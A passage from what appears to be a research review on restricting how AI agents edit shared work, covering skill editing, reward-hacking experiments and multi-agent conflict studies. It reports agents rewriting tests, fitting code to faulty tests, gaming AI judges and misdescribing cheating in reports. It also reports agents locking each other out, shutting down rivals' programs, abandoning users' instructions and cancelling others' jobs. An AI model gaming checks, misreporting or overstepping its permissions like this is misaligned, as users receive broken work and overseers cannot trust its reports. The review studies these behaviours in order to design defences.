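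Synapse's software divides a skill document into separate instructions and records each one's position. A model can propose an edit, such as rewriting an instruction, deleting it or inserting another after it. The software makes that edit and leaves every other instruction unchanged. It keeps the edit only if an agent using the revised skill passes more tests in a separate validation set.

Editing one instruction can change how an agent behaves on questions that involve other instructions, even if their wording stays the same. After Synapse fixed the instruction about units, an agent added a comma to an amount on a receipt and got a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The agent had not reported using the edited instruction on that question. Synapse found the error because it also reruns tests that involve neighbouring instructions, but it accepted the edit because the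 revised skill passed more validation tests overall.

Li and colleagues compared Synapse with a version that edited the skill as ordinary text, with a limit of 120 added or deleted lines per edit. Synapse scored 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points higher in four comparisons, which is 2 to 10 more correct answers on tests of 125 or 374 questions. The simpler version also ran fewer tests on each edit, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from typed edits and how much from better testing.

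Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Language*, train agents to manage the text they are currently working with. An agent can delete, rewrite or append blocks of text, but the system instructions are read-only. With one base model, this raised average success on four sets of programming and computer tasks from 48.3% to 53.9% and cut token use by 36%. An agent trained to make the same edits through ordinary tool calls scored 47.3%, so how an agent expresses an edit can matter as well as which edits it can make.

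The researchers did not remove individual operators to see what each contributed. They found that agents dropped text more often than they rewrote it, but rewriting removed slightly more text in total. Agents usually condensed the blocks they rewrote to about a fifth of their length.

The training examples also restricted when an agent could edit a block. One model read the complete record of a task and released a block for editing only if it could cite the event after which the agent no longer needed the block. This rule is harder to apply to a shared playbook, because nobody knows everything future agents will need.

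### Who should be able to delete

Insertions and patches are the safest edits for preserving knowledge, as long as software copies the remaining text. Deletion and merging keep the text usable, but a mistake can remove something that another agent depends on. Designers should therefore make deletion and merging a separate permission rather than part of every agent's right to edit.

GRACE offers some support for this, because its editing stage could not merge items. But that stage could still remove items, and the same model carried out both stages. The results therefore support having a separate consolidation step more strongly than they support giving that step to a separate agent. None of these experiments varied only who could delete items.

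Other systems limit who can edit a shared memory, or when an edit is allowed. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), owners have full control of a shared memory, stewards can edit its contents, and viewers can read it but can't change the shared version. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a memory-writing agent that may delete an entry only if a later task disproves it, and must give a reason. The recorded result of the task overrides the claims of the agent that performed it. *MEMOIR* (2026) applies a merge only if several judging models find that it preserves the information needed to answer questions. This check could still fail if the judges tend to miss the same errors or don't anticipate a future question.

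The most useful protection is probably a read-only copy of the original evidence. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can revise its conclusions but not the recorded history behind them, so it can later return to an observation it misinterpreted. With such a record, a designer could let ordinary agents add notes and flag bad ones, while a separate consolidator decides what to remove from the working playbook. The consolidator should see results from all the agents that use the playbook, because a note that one agent never needs may be essential to another.

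## Experiments on edit permissions and reward hacking

An agent can get a score it hasn't earned by changing the scorer, for example by rewriting a test so that broken code passes. It can also make permitted edits that raise the score without improving the work. Making the tests read-only stops agents from rewriting them but not from tailoring their work to them. How much a read-only rule helps therefore depends on how agents cheat, which varies widely between models and tasks.

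### Tasks that agents can pass only by cheating

When an agent passes a test, it is usually hard to tell whether it cheated. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by using tasks that agents could not pass honestly. They had a model alter the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specifications. They told agents to put the specification first and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passed had cheated.

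Suppose the specification asks for a function that doubles a number. In a "one-off" version of the task, the test for doubling 2 expects 5 instead of 4. A "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a second one that expects 5, which contradicts both the first test and the specification.

Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks and 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems that often involve several files. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which consists of shorter programming puzzles. Models cheated more often on tasks that had been easier in their original form.

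These rates describe what agents do when they can't succeed honestly, so they don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 problems. On the 145 problems with valid tests, the agents wrote code that merely reproduced expected answers in 0% to 2.1% of cases. On the other nine, whose tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules, the rate was 22% to 44%. Nine problems are too few for precise estimates, but the difference is large enough to suggest that repairing a bad test could prevent more cheating than locking it.

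### Full access, read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access on the SWE-bench tasks: agents could read and edit the tests, only read them, or not see them at all. Software enforced the read-only rule by restoring any altered tests before it scored an agent's work.

Making tests read-only helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, because altering tests was their main way of cheating. On the conflicting tasks, altering tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their cheating, and a read-only rule left three of these available because they require no change to the tests.

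Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Without the tests, even an honest agent has less information about what the code should do. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on the original tasks.

A designer can also show agents some tests and hide others. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The hidden tests caught most solutions that only reproduced the visible answers. But three of Claude Code's solutions passed every hidden test without solving the general problem, because the tests covered too few kinds of input.

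Read access alone can let agents inflate their scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that could read stored results from earlier evaluations, which contained the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract-analysis cases. With those files removed and no tools, the same written skill scored 68.1%. A read-only rule would not have prevented this, because the agents didn't need to change anything.

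### Cheating without touching the tests

In newer experiments, agents have rarely altered the tests even when they could. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model attempted every task six times under different conditions.

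| Model | Attempts with cheating | Attempts in which the agent edited the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 0 |

Agents edited the tests in only 27 of the 467 attempts that involved cheating. In the rest, they changed their own code to satisfy the faulty test. Ozer and Nti did not try protecting the tests, but even if protection had prevented all 27 cases and none of those agents had cheated in another way, the overall cheating rate would have fallen only from 56% to 52%.

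In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) used the LiveCodeBench tasks from *ImpossibleBench* and explicitly allowed agents to modify the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. None of the 55 cases of cheating across all the runs in that part of the research left an altered test behind.

Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in the experiment by Ozer and Nti, but it cheated on 43% of the one-off tasks in Ghosh's. The tasks and instructions differed in several ways, so the reason for the gap isn't clear. One possible reason is that Ozer and Nti's agents submitted a report with their work and could use it to explain that a test was wrong, whereas in Ghosh's experiment the session ended as soon as a submission passed.

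Current agents still sometimes tamper with the scorer. Both experiments used small, self-contained programs, where an agent can easily change its own code to fit a test. In longer tasks with more files, tampering with trusted files is still a common form of reward hacking. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 314 recorded runs with reward hacking from three collections of agent tasks. In the largest collection, gaining control of files that the scorer trusted was one of the two main types. The researchers picked these runs for study, so the runs show what kinds of cheating occur but not how common cheating is.

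### Moving the scorer out of reach

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) directly compared editable and protected scorers. Agents had to improve a machine-learning model, and a script in their workspace measured the result. In the protected version, agents could still edit that script, but the official score came from an untouched copy elsewhere.

Agents successfully tampered with the script in half of the runs when it determined the score, and in none when the outside copy did. This drop is partly true by definition, because changing an unused script can't change the score. The experiment used two small, weak language models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen. It also combined the results of two agent designs with equal numbers of runs, so one design might have been responsible for all the tampering.

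Protecting the scorer lengthened a typical run by 25% to 31%. The full set of protections added only about 2% to the run time of a control agent that changed nothing. Most of the extra time therefore came from how the protected system handled agents' edits and repeated evaluations.

Atinafu and Cohen also wrote scripts that attacked the system, either by altering the scorer or by using test data during training. When only the scorer or only the test data was protected, every attack through the unprotected one succeeded. Protecting both stopped all the attacks. A designer who makes one file read-only therefore needs to check what else can affect the score.

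*BenchShield* estimated how many of its recorded exploits various protections would have made impossible. Making task files read-only would have blocked the exploit in about a third of the tasks where agents had gained control of trusted files. In the rest, agents used other methods, such as changing the environment in which the scorer ran. Running the scorer in a separate environment would have been much more effective, blocking the exploit in 82% to 95% of affected tasks for four of the seven types of exploit.

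None of the protections helped when the scorer accepted inadequate work or treated a failed check as a pass. Those faults are in how the scorer interprets its input, so an agent can benefit from them without any special access.

Ghosh found that protecting the tests only after an agent has failed several times would often be too late. In 16 of the 55 cases, the agent wrote code to fit the faulty test before running any tests, and the number of failures in a row predicted cheating no better than chance. In longer tasks, agents usually do honest work first. The median first attempt at cheating in the *BenchShield* runs came 60% of the way through. A rule that protects the tests for the whole run avoids having to predict when an agent will cheat.

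### A way to report a faulty task

An agent that faces an impossible test has little choice but to cheat or fail. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to stop and flag the task for a person instead. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. Agents could have used the option to avoid hard but possible tasks, yet performance on the original tasks fell relatively little.

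Clearer instructions can have a similar effect. Ozer and Nti repeated their tasks after adding a sentence that gave the specification priority over any test that contradicted it, and told agents to leave such a test failing and explain the conflict. The instructions also said that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in any of the 280 new attempts, and the agent reported the problem in 279 of them.

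This suggests that many agents had cheated because their instructions didn't say whether the tests or the specification mattered more. The result may not carry over to complex work. Zhong and colleagues also tried stricter instructions, which told agents to stop and explain a flawed test instead of fitting their code to it. GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% on the LiveCodeBench puzzles, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

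Ghosh compared several single-sentence additions on the same 60 tasks, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had originally cheated 22 times. Sonnet cheated 8 times when told that an AI would review the session, and 6 times when told either that a person would review the work or that the session was recorded. It cheated once when forbidden from fitting its code to particular tests. None of the sentences reduced the number of solvable tasks that Sonnet solved.

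Warnings about oversight are less reliable with other models. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, telling models that a human auditor would review every file change cut Kimi K3's cheating from 57 of 60 attempts to 26. The warning had no clear effect on Qwen, DeepSeek or Gemini, although the clearer instruction worked on all of these models.

Designers should also ask agents for a final report. When Ghosh asked for one, the agent disclosed what it had done in all 55 cases of cheating, whereas Sonnet and Opus never mentioned their cheating without being asked. In the other experiment, however, two AI judges agreed that only 30% of cheating agents had clearly explained the conflict in their reports, and 22% had described code that broke the specification as if it complied.

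### Permitted edits that please the scorer

Even when agents cannot edit the scorer, they can raise their scores by producing work that passes its tests but doesn't meet users' needs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system's core. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as a user would need them. For example, visible tests for a database might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query.

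The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

If an agent passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, Δ is 38 percentage points. Agents passed almost all of the visible tests, but Δ reached 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks that needed more than 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in Δ, so small tasks could have large gaps too.

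The name "reward hacking gap" overstates what the measure can show. An agent that honestly tries and fails to connect a database's features has the same gap as one that deliberately fits its code to the visible tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, which could just mean that they made more mistakes. Either way, though, the user receives a program that passes the visible tests but doesn't work.

Zhao and colleagues found that as agents repeatedly revised their programs against the visible tests, the typical gap never disappeared and the worst gaps often grew. Some later edits addressed one visible test at a time without improving the code that the features shared.

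The same pattern appears when a model scores essays. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise essays in response to a judge model's ratings and comments. The ratings rose, but human judges saw no matching improvement and sometimes saw a decline. The writer and the judge could be the same underlying model, and so share its weaknesses. The gap between the ratings and human judgment depended on the model's size and on how much of the conversation the writer and the judge both saw. Those models are now old, but many pipelines still use one model both to write and to judge.

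Training can strengthen this effect because it changes the model doing the writing. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained on scores from an AI judge that used a list of criteria. As training went on, the model increasingly claimed in its answers that they met the criteria, even when they lacked the required explanation, and the judge could still give them high scores. The researchers regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion it accepted. Designers could also require quotations when one agent reviews another's edits, since this check adds little work.

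Padding can fool a judge as well as false claims can. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a small model to judge answers to school mathematics problems. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the share of correct answers peaked early and the answers filled with meaningless symbols. A stronger judge would probably be harder to fool this way. A penalty that kept the trained model close to its original behaviour prevented the worst of the reward hacking. The penalty resembles a cumulative limit, except that it restricts changes to the model rather than to the text.

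An edit restriction would not necessarily block an edit that raises an agent's score without adding anything of substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a case in which a self-improving agent made such an edit while following all the format rules. A word limit would favour this kind of edit if real improvements took more words.

A designer can't forbid an agent to edit the scorer when writing the evaluation is part of the agent's job. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks without encouraging them to cheat. The models cheated in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, such as analysing data and reporting the result, but in 2.9% of attempts at narrow programming tasks. One of the open-ended tasks asked the agent to build the test that would certify another model, and every model that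 attempted it took advantage of grading its own work.

The kind of task mattered much more than which model attempted it. Huang and colleagues did not compare editable scorers with protected ones, so it is unclear how much of the tenfold difference comes from control over the evaluation. The open-ended tasks also produced claims that are harder to check, which could explain part of the difference. A safer arrangement would let the agent propose an evaluation but have someone else run it on fresh data. A harness that lets agents change only a task's pass mark protects the task's description, but the agents still grade themselves.

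### When the best edit is no edit

Agents can also earn a shared reward by leaving the work to others. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes pairs of agents trained together to solve problems, with one planning and monitoring the work and the other carrying it out. In some pairs, one agent ended up doing almost all the work while the other contributed little, which the researchers call lazy agent behaviour. These pairs did no better than a single agent.

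The researchers trace this partly to a training formula that favoured shorter exchanges, since an agent can shorten an exchange by leaving its partner to finish the work. To reduce the problem, they estimated how much each agent's contributions influenced what followed and included this in the reward. In an editing pipeline, rewarding influence would discourage a lazy reviewer from approving every draft, but it could also encourage changes that don't improve the text.

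A penalty on edit size gives agents more reason to do nothing. Suppose every agent receives 1 if the final report is correct and 0 if it isn't. An agent finds an error whose correction takes 40 words and would raise the chance of a correct report from 80% to 85%. If the agent that edits loses 0.001 per word, the correction brings a penalty of 0.04 but an expected gain of 0.05, so the agent makes it.

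Now suppose another agent will correct the same error half the time if the first one waits. Waiting then gives the first agent half the benefit on average. Editing immediately would add only 0.025 and still subtract 0.04, so the first agent does better by waiting. If the second agent reasons the same way, neither corrects the error.

More generally, let g be the increase in the chance of success, q the probability that someone else makes the correction, c the penalty per word and s the number of words. Editing pays only if

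(1 − q) × g > c × s.

Adding agents tends to raise q, so a penalty that works well for one agent can discourage necessary corrections in a team. A hard edit limit doesn't discourage small corrections, because edits below the limit aren't penalized, but it may block the 40-word correction entirely.

The training reward for small repairs described earlier avoids part of this problem by penalising only changes beyond the known size of the correct repair. When nobody knows that size, a designer could penalise edits only if a later check finds them unnecessary. An agent that found the error would then have no reason to leave it for someone else. The designer should also reward agents for reporting that no change is needed, so that a careful agent with nothing to correct doesn't look the same as a lazy one.

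### Does cheating move elsewhere?

A common objection to edit restrictions is that they only change how agents cheat. To test this, a researcher has to measure all cheating before and after the restriction, not just the kind it blocks. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, cheating on 30 by editing the tests and on 10 in other ways. The tests then become read-only. If agents now cheat on 10 tasks, the restriction has removed the blocked cheating. If they cheat on 40, all of it has moved. If they cheat on 25, half has moved. In general, provided that nothing else has changed,

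share moved = (all cheating after − other cheating before) ÷ blocked cheating before.

In the experiment by Atinafu and Cohen, blocking one form of cheating did not lead agents to switch to another. Agents never tried to use the test data, whether or not the researchers had protected the scorer. But the models were weak and had little chance to discover that their first method no longer worked.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides better evidence against the objection. It gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly, and checked for six kinds of exploit. Blocking shortcuts reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still completed as many tasks. Even if every remaining exploit had replaced a blocked one, models would have switched to another exploit in at most about an eighth of the cases where they had cheated before. In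 one example, o3 copied an answer from a file that wasn't mentioned in the task, but solved the task honestly once it could no longer access the file.

This result probably depended in part on the tasks having an honest solution. An agent blocked from a convenient shortcut can still do such a task honestly, but on the impossible tasks it can only fail or cheat in another way. Thaman also found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Automatic rules classified the exploits, so a new kind of cheating could have gone unnoticed, although a check of 50 runs that the rules had passed found none.

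Agents could also move their cheating somewhere less closely watched. Ghosh tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 an extra tool and falsely telling it that nobody recorded how it used the tool. None of the remaining cheating moved to that tool, but there were only four cases.

The strongest support for the objection comes from repeated optimisation. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated societies that add a new rule each time someone finds a loophole. For up to 100 rounds, models looked for high-scoring strategies under the changing rules. Scores mostly peaked early, but the models kept finding new loopholes. Some later strategies were old exploits, changed only in appearance to comply with the wording of the new rules. The exploits persisted unless a new rule corrected the reward itself.

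These rules governed simulated institutions rather than file edits, and some of the disguised strategies scored poorly. A restriction can therefore reduce the reward from an exploit without ending it. The contrast with Thaman's results still makes sense, because Thaman's agents met a restricted environment without any training in it, whereas these models had many rounds to adapt. A designer who trains agents under an edit restriction should expect more cheating to shift elsewhere than a test of agents without that training would suggest.

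## Experiments with several AI agents changing the same work

Agents that share a task can ruin each other's work even if none of them is trying to fool a scorer. They may have conflicting instructions, repeat each other's work or make changes that clash only when combined. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens, but so far they have mostly varied the model, the number of agents and whether the agents can talk to each other, rather than which edits the agents may make.

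### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model received conflicting orders, each to convert the same Python program into a different language. All three had full control of the machine that held the program, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

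With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types:

- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents give up.
- Truce: all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down.
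- No settlement: the conflict is still going on when time runs out.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never settled. Most conflicts between copies of Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models ended within two hours.

The figure for Mythos 5 makes its agents look more peaceful than they were, because Anthropic counted as truces some episodes in which one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. During the lockout, that agent had sole control of the program.

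A truce also may not be what the users wanted. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. In one contest, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then let it take over the program and abandoned their own users' instructions.

In the model of Wikipedia's edit wars, two editors who can never change their minds fight forever. These agents also had fixed orders, but many of them stopped work, explained the conflict in a file or a note attached to a change, and asked for a person to decide, an option the model's editors don't have. A designer who restricts editing should therefore keep a place where every agent can leave a note.

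All the agents had full control in every episode, so the experiment can't show whether restrictions would have helped. Denying agents control over each other's accounts and programs would have prevented most of the lockouts. But the agents' orders would still have conflicted, because only one version of the program could serve its users. Agents confined to their own folders would probably have competed for control of the setting that determines which version runs.

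### Keeping out of each other's files

Anthropic also tested agents that had the same goal. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own machine. The agents in a swarm shared a forum and a code repository, and they changed the code through pull requests.

The researchers tracked the fraction of pull requests that entered the shared code, and how much the agents worked on the same files. For one agent and one file, code sharing is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. An agent's overall score is the average across its files, with more weight on files where it wrote a larger proportion. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another of the same length. Other agents wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so its score is

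0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

A score of 0 means nobody else wrote any part of the agent's files, and a score near 1 means the agent mostly made small contributions to files that others had written.

Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most of them open. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Larger swarms merged a smaller fraction of their pull requests.

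Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but they avoided conflict by hardly working together. The typical agent wrote nearly all of each file it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also sharing files, and its sharing was high only compared with the other models.

File ownership is therefore a workable way to avoid conflicting edits, and agents can adopt it without a rule requiring it. But an agent that stays out of other agents' files can't correct mistakes in them. The experiment doesn't show how much this matters, because every swarm produced a bad game, with a baffling interface and a steep learning curve. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. The merge rate measures only whether changes fitted together as text, so a high rate doesn't mean that they improved the game.

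Someone also has to decide which agent owns which file. If the agents each chose for themselves, many might choose the same file, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named their separate lines of work "mvp-game-loop".

Giving a file to whichever agent asks first could also lead agents to flood the system with requests. When Anthropic had agents compete for space in a job queue, the agents wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Having software assign the files would avoid both problems.

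The agents in the game experiment chose for themselves whether to share files, so the experiment doesn't show what enforced ownership would do. Enforcement might have helped Sonnet 4.6 merge more of its changes, or it might have produced 80 files that didn't work together.

### Merging that never fails

Another approach lets agents write in the same document at once while software merges their edits automatically. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested this with up to five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents built small web programs, such as a tic-tac-toe game, in a document stored as a conflict-free replicated data type.

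One agent first writes an outline with placeholders for the missing parts. Other agents then fill in the placeholders, and they claim each one as follows:

1. The agent looks for a placeholder that nobody has claimed.
2. It writes its own name next to the placeholder.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds for other agents' changes to arrive.
4. It looks again, and starts work only if its own name is still there.

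If two agents claim a placeholder at the same moment, every copy of the document eventually keeps the same agent's name, so only one agent should go ahead. Pugachev proves this assuming that all the copies agree by the time the agents look again. However, Pugachev also reports that updates typically took 50 milliseconds and some took 200 or more, so two agents could occasionally both see their own names and start the same work.

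Pugachev ran each of six tasks 50 times with agents working in parallel and 50 times with the work done in sequence, for 600 runs in total.

| Task | Time in sequence | Time in parallel | Change in length of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45 s | 36 s | −11% |
| Registration form | 56 s | 52 s | +10% |
| Text editor | 69 s | 64 s | −12% |
| Timer | 56 s | 76 s | +82% |
| Dashboard | 64 s | 83 s | +98% |
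| Algorithm visualiser | 66 s | 93 s | +189% |

Parallel work ranged from 21% faster to 39% slower, and was 13% slower on average. Pugachev attributes most of the slowdown to longer programs, since the parallel agents took less time per character of code in five of the six tasks. But extra code is only worth a longer wait if it makes the program better. An AI judge gave both ways of working almost the same overall scores, but rated the parallel agents' programs 25% higher for efficiency and 8% lower for code quality. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nobody compared its ratings with human ones.

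The copies ended up identical in every run, as the theory of these data types predicts. The merged code could still contradict itself, for example by defining the same thing twice or by passing text to a function that expected a number. Pugachev inspected 60 of the 600 runs and estimated that 5–10% had such conflicts. But the paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, and the overall rate can't be lower than both, so the true rate is unclear, though evidently above zero.

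The sequential and parallel runs used the same kind of document, so the experiment measures the effect of working in parallel, not the effect of the merging method. Pugachev did not compare that method with locking files or with any restriction on edits. The agents' message history was append-only, but in every version of the experiment they could freely delete and replace code.

### Agreeing where to edit but not what to write

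Many conflicts of meaning come from agents that don't know enough about each other's plans. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether letting agents talk to each other solves this. Its 652 tasks were based on 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible, but adding them usually meant changing the same lines or lines that depended on each other.

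Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on a separate copy of the code. The agents could message each other at any time, but neither could look at the other's copy. When both had finished, software merged their changes and ran tests for both features. A small model first resolved trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so that pairs didn't fail because of formatting.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. The pairs used up to a fifth of their actions on messages. With most models, the messages significantly reduced the number of merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate.

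Khatua and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents have to agree on. To avoid a merge conflict, they only have to agree on who edits which lines, but to pass the tests, they also have to agree on what the code should do. Pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned line numbers more often, and the conflict rate was 29% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 52% otherwise. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

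This is a problem for any rule that gives each agent its own lines or files, because the rule enforces the first kind of agreement, which the agents could often reach by talking, but doesn't help them reach the second.

The researchers also read the records of 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly announced its plan, but its partner worked as if the announced code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't verify the report because it couldn't see the first agent's copy. Read-only access to that copy would have let it look. Khatua and colleagues did not test this, although they recommend ways for agents to verify each other's claims.

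In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, and each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would fall to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that the agents also interfered with each other.

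These models are now old, and teams of newer ones may do better. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and their scores differed significantly from a single agent's in only one of the four comparisons. The products it tested let a lead agent divide up the work and assemble the results, whereas the agents in *CooperBench* had to coordinate as equals. Better models and better organisation could both have narrowed the gap between teams and single agents.

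### Making agents read before they act

A team can also fail because an agent finishes the job before it has read what the others want. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this with AI assistants for groups of 4, 8 or 16 people who shared a food order or a booking. In each of 25 scenarios, one person made a specific request. In one, a man with coeliac disease wanted two cheap side dishes so that more of the group's budget would go to his colleagues.

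A single agent that served everyone honoured the request about twice as often as a team in which each person had their own agent. The team's agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but if it arrived during that agent's turn, the agent didn't see it until the turn ended and might already have ordered. Depending on the model, only 47–67% of the ordering agents had seen the request when they ordered. Those that had seen it honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for those that hadn't.

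The researchers then changed the software so that an agent couldn't place an order until it had read all its messages. This rule restricts when an agent may act rather than what it may change. It resembles Hellerstein and Alvaro's fix for the online shopping cart, in which a server waits for the shopper's earlier requests before completing the checkout. To test the rule, the researchers reran episodes in which a team had ignored the request.

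| Change to the software | Opus 5: request honoured on rerun | Sonnet 5: request honoured on rerun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| An agent must read its messages before ordering | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each person's items and approval by each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Many teams succeeded the second time by luck, so the first row is the right baseline. Compared with it, the message rule raised success by 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. The further gain from notes and approvals could be due to chance. Restricting who could order made no clear difference, because a lead can also order before reading its messages.

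Paliskara and colleagues reran only failures, so these results don't show whether the rule would spoil orders that had gone well. The restaurant stopped taking orders after 21 minutes, and an agent that has to keep reading messages could miss the deadline. Another agent could also block an order on purpose by sending one message after another. These agents had no reason to try that, but agents with incompatible orders might.

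### Rules against changing other people's items

Some of the food orders went wrong because agents changed items that belonged to someone else. In 65–77% of team episodes, depending on the model, an agent made at least one edit that went against the request, such as removing a dish the person had asked for.

Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents written house rules, one of which prohibited removing or swapping another person's items unless that person's agent had agreed by message. The rules raised the overall share of requests that teams honoured from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. A single agent serving everyone honoured 88% with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5.

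But the agents often ignored the rule about other people's items. With the house rules, harmful edits to those items fell by a quarter for Opus 5 and by more than half for Sonnet 5. More than 90% of the remaining harmful edits came before the owner's agent had sent the editing agent any message, so the owner's agent couldn't have agreed to them. This is strong evidence that designers should enforce such a rule in software where possible.

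The researchers also built an enforced version, in which only a person's own agent could remove items from that person's part of the order. Other agents could still add items there, so for them that part was append-only. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to testing an append-only rule on a team of AI agents. The researchers tried it and several other changes on about half of the scenarios, and they recommend the message rule as the fix for these orders. Preventing removals couldn't stop every harmful edit, because an agent could still add a dish that the person had declined.

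In another set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Yet the group usually achieved more in total in episodes with such interference than in episodes of the same scenario without it, possibly because the agents stopped jobs that mattered less. A ban on such interference would protect the owners of those jobs, but the group might get less done unless somebody else set priorities.

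Teams with a lead agent to set priorities did better than a team without one, both when only the lead could start, stop or change jobs and when it could only give advice. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having clear priorities rather than from restricting the other agents' permissions.

A similar experiment with shared code supports the same conclusion. Four agents each had a fix to merge before a deadline, but there wasn't time to test all four. Opus 5 teams merged 81% of the achievable value, compared with 92% for a single agent. When the researchers told the team which fixes mattered most and had a lead drop the last one, the team merged 97%, although they ran this version only five times per scenario.

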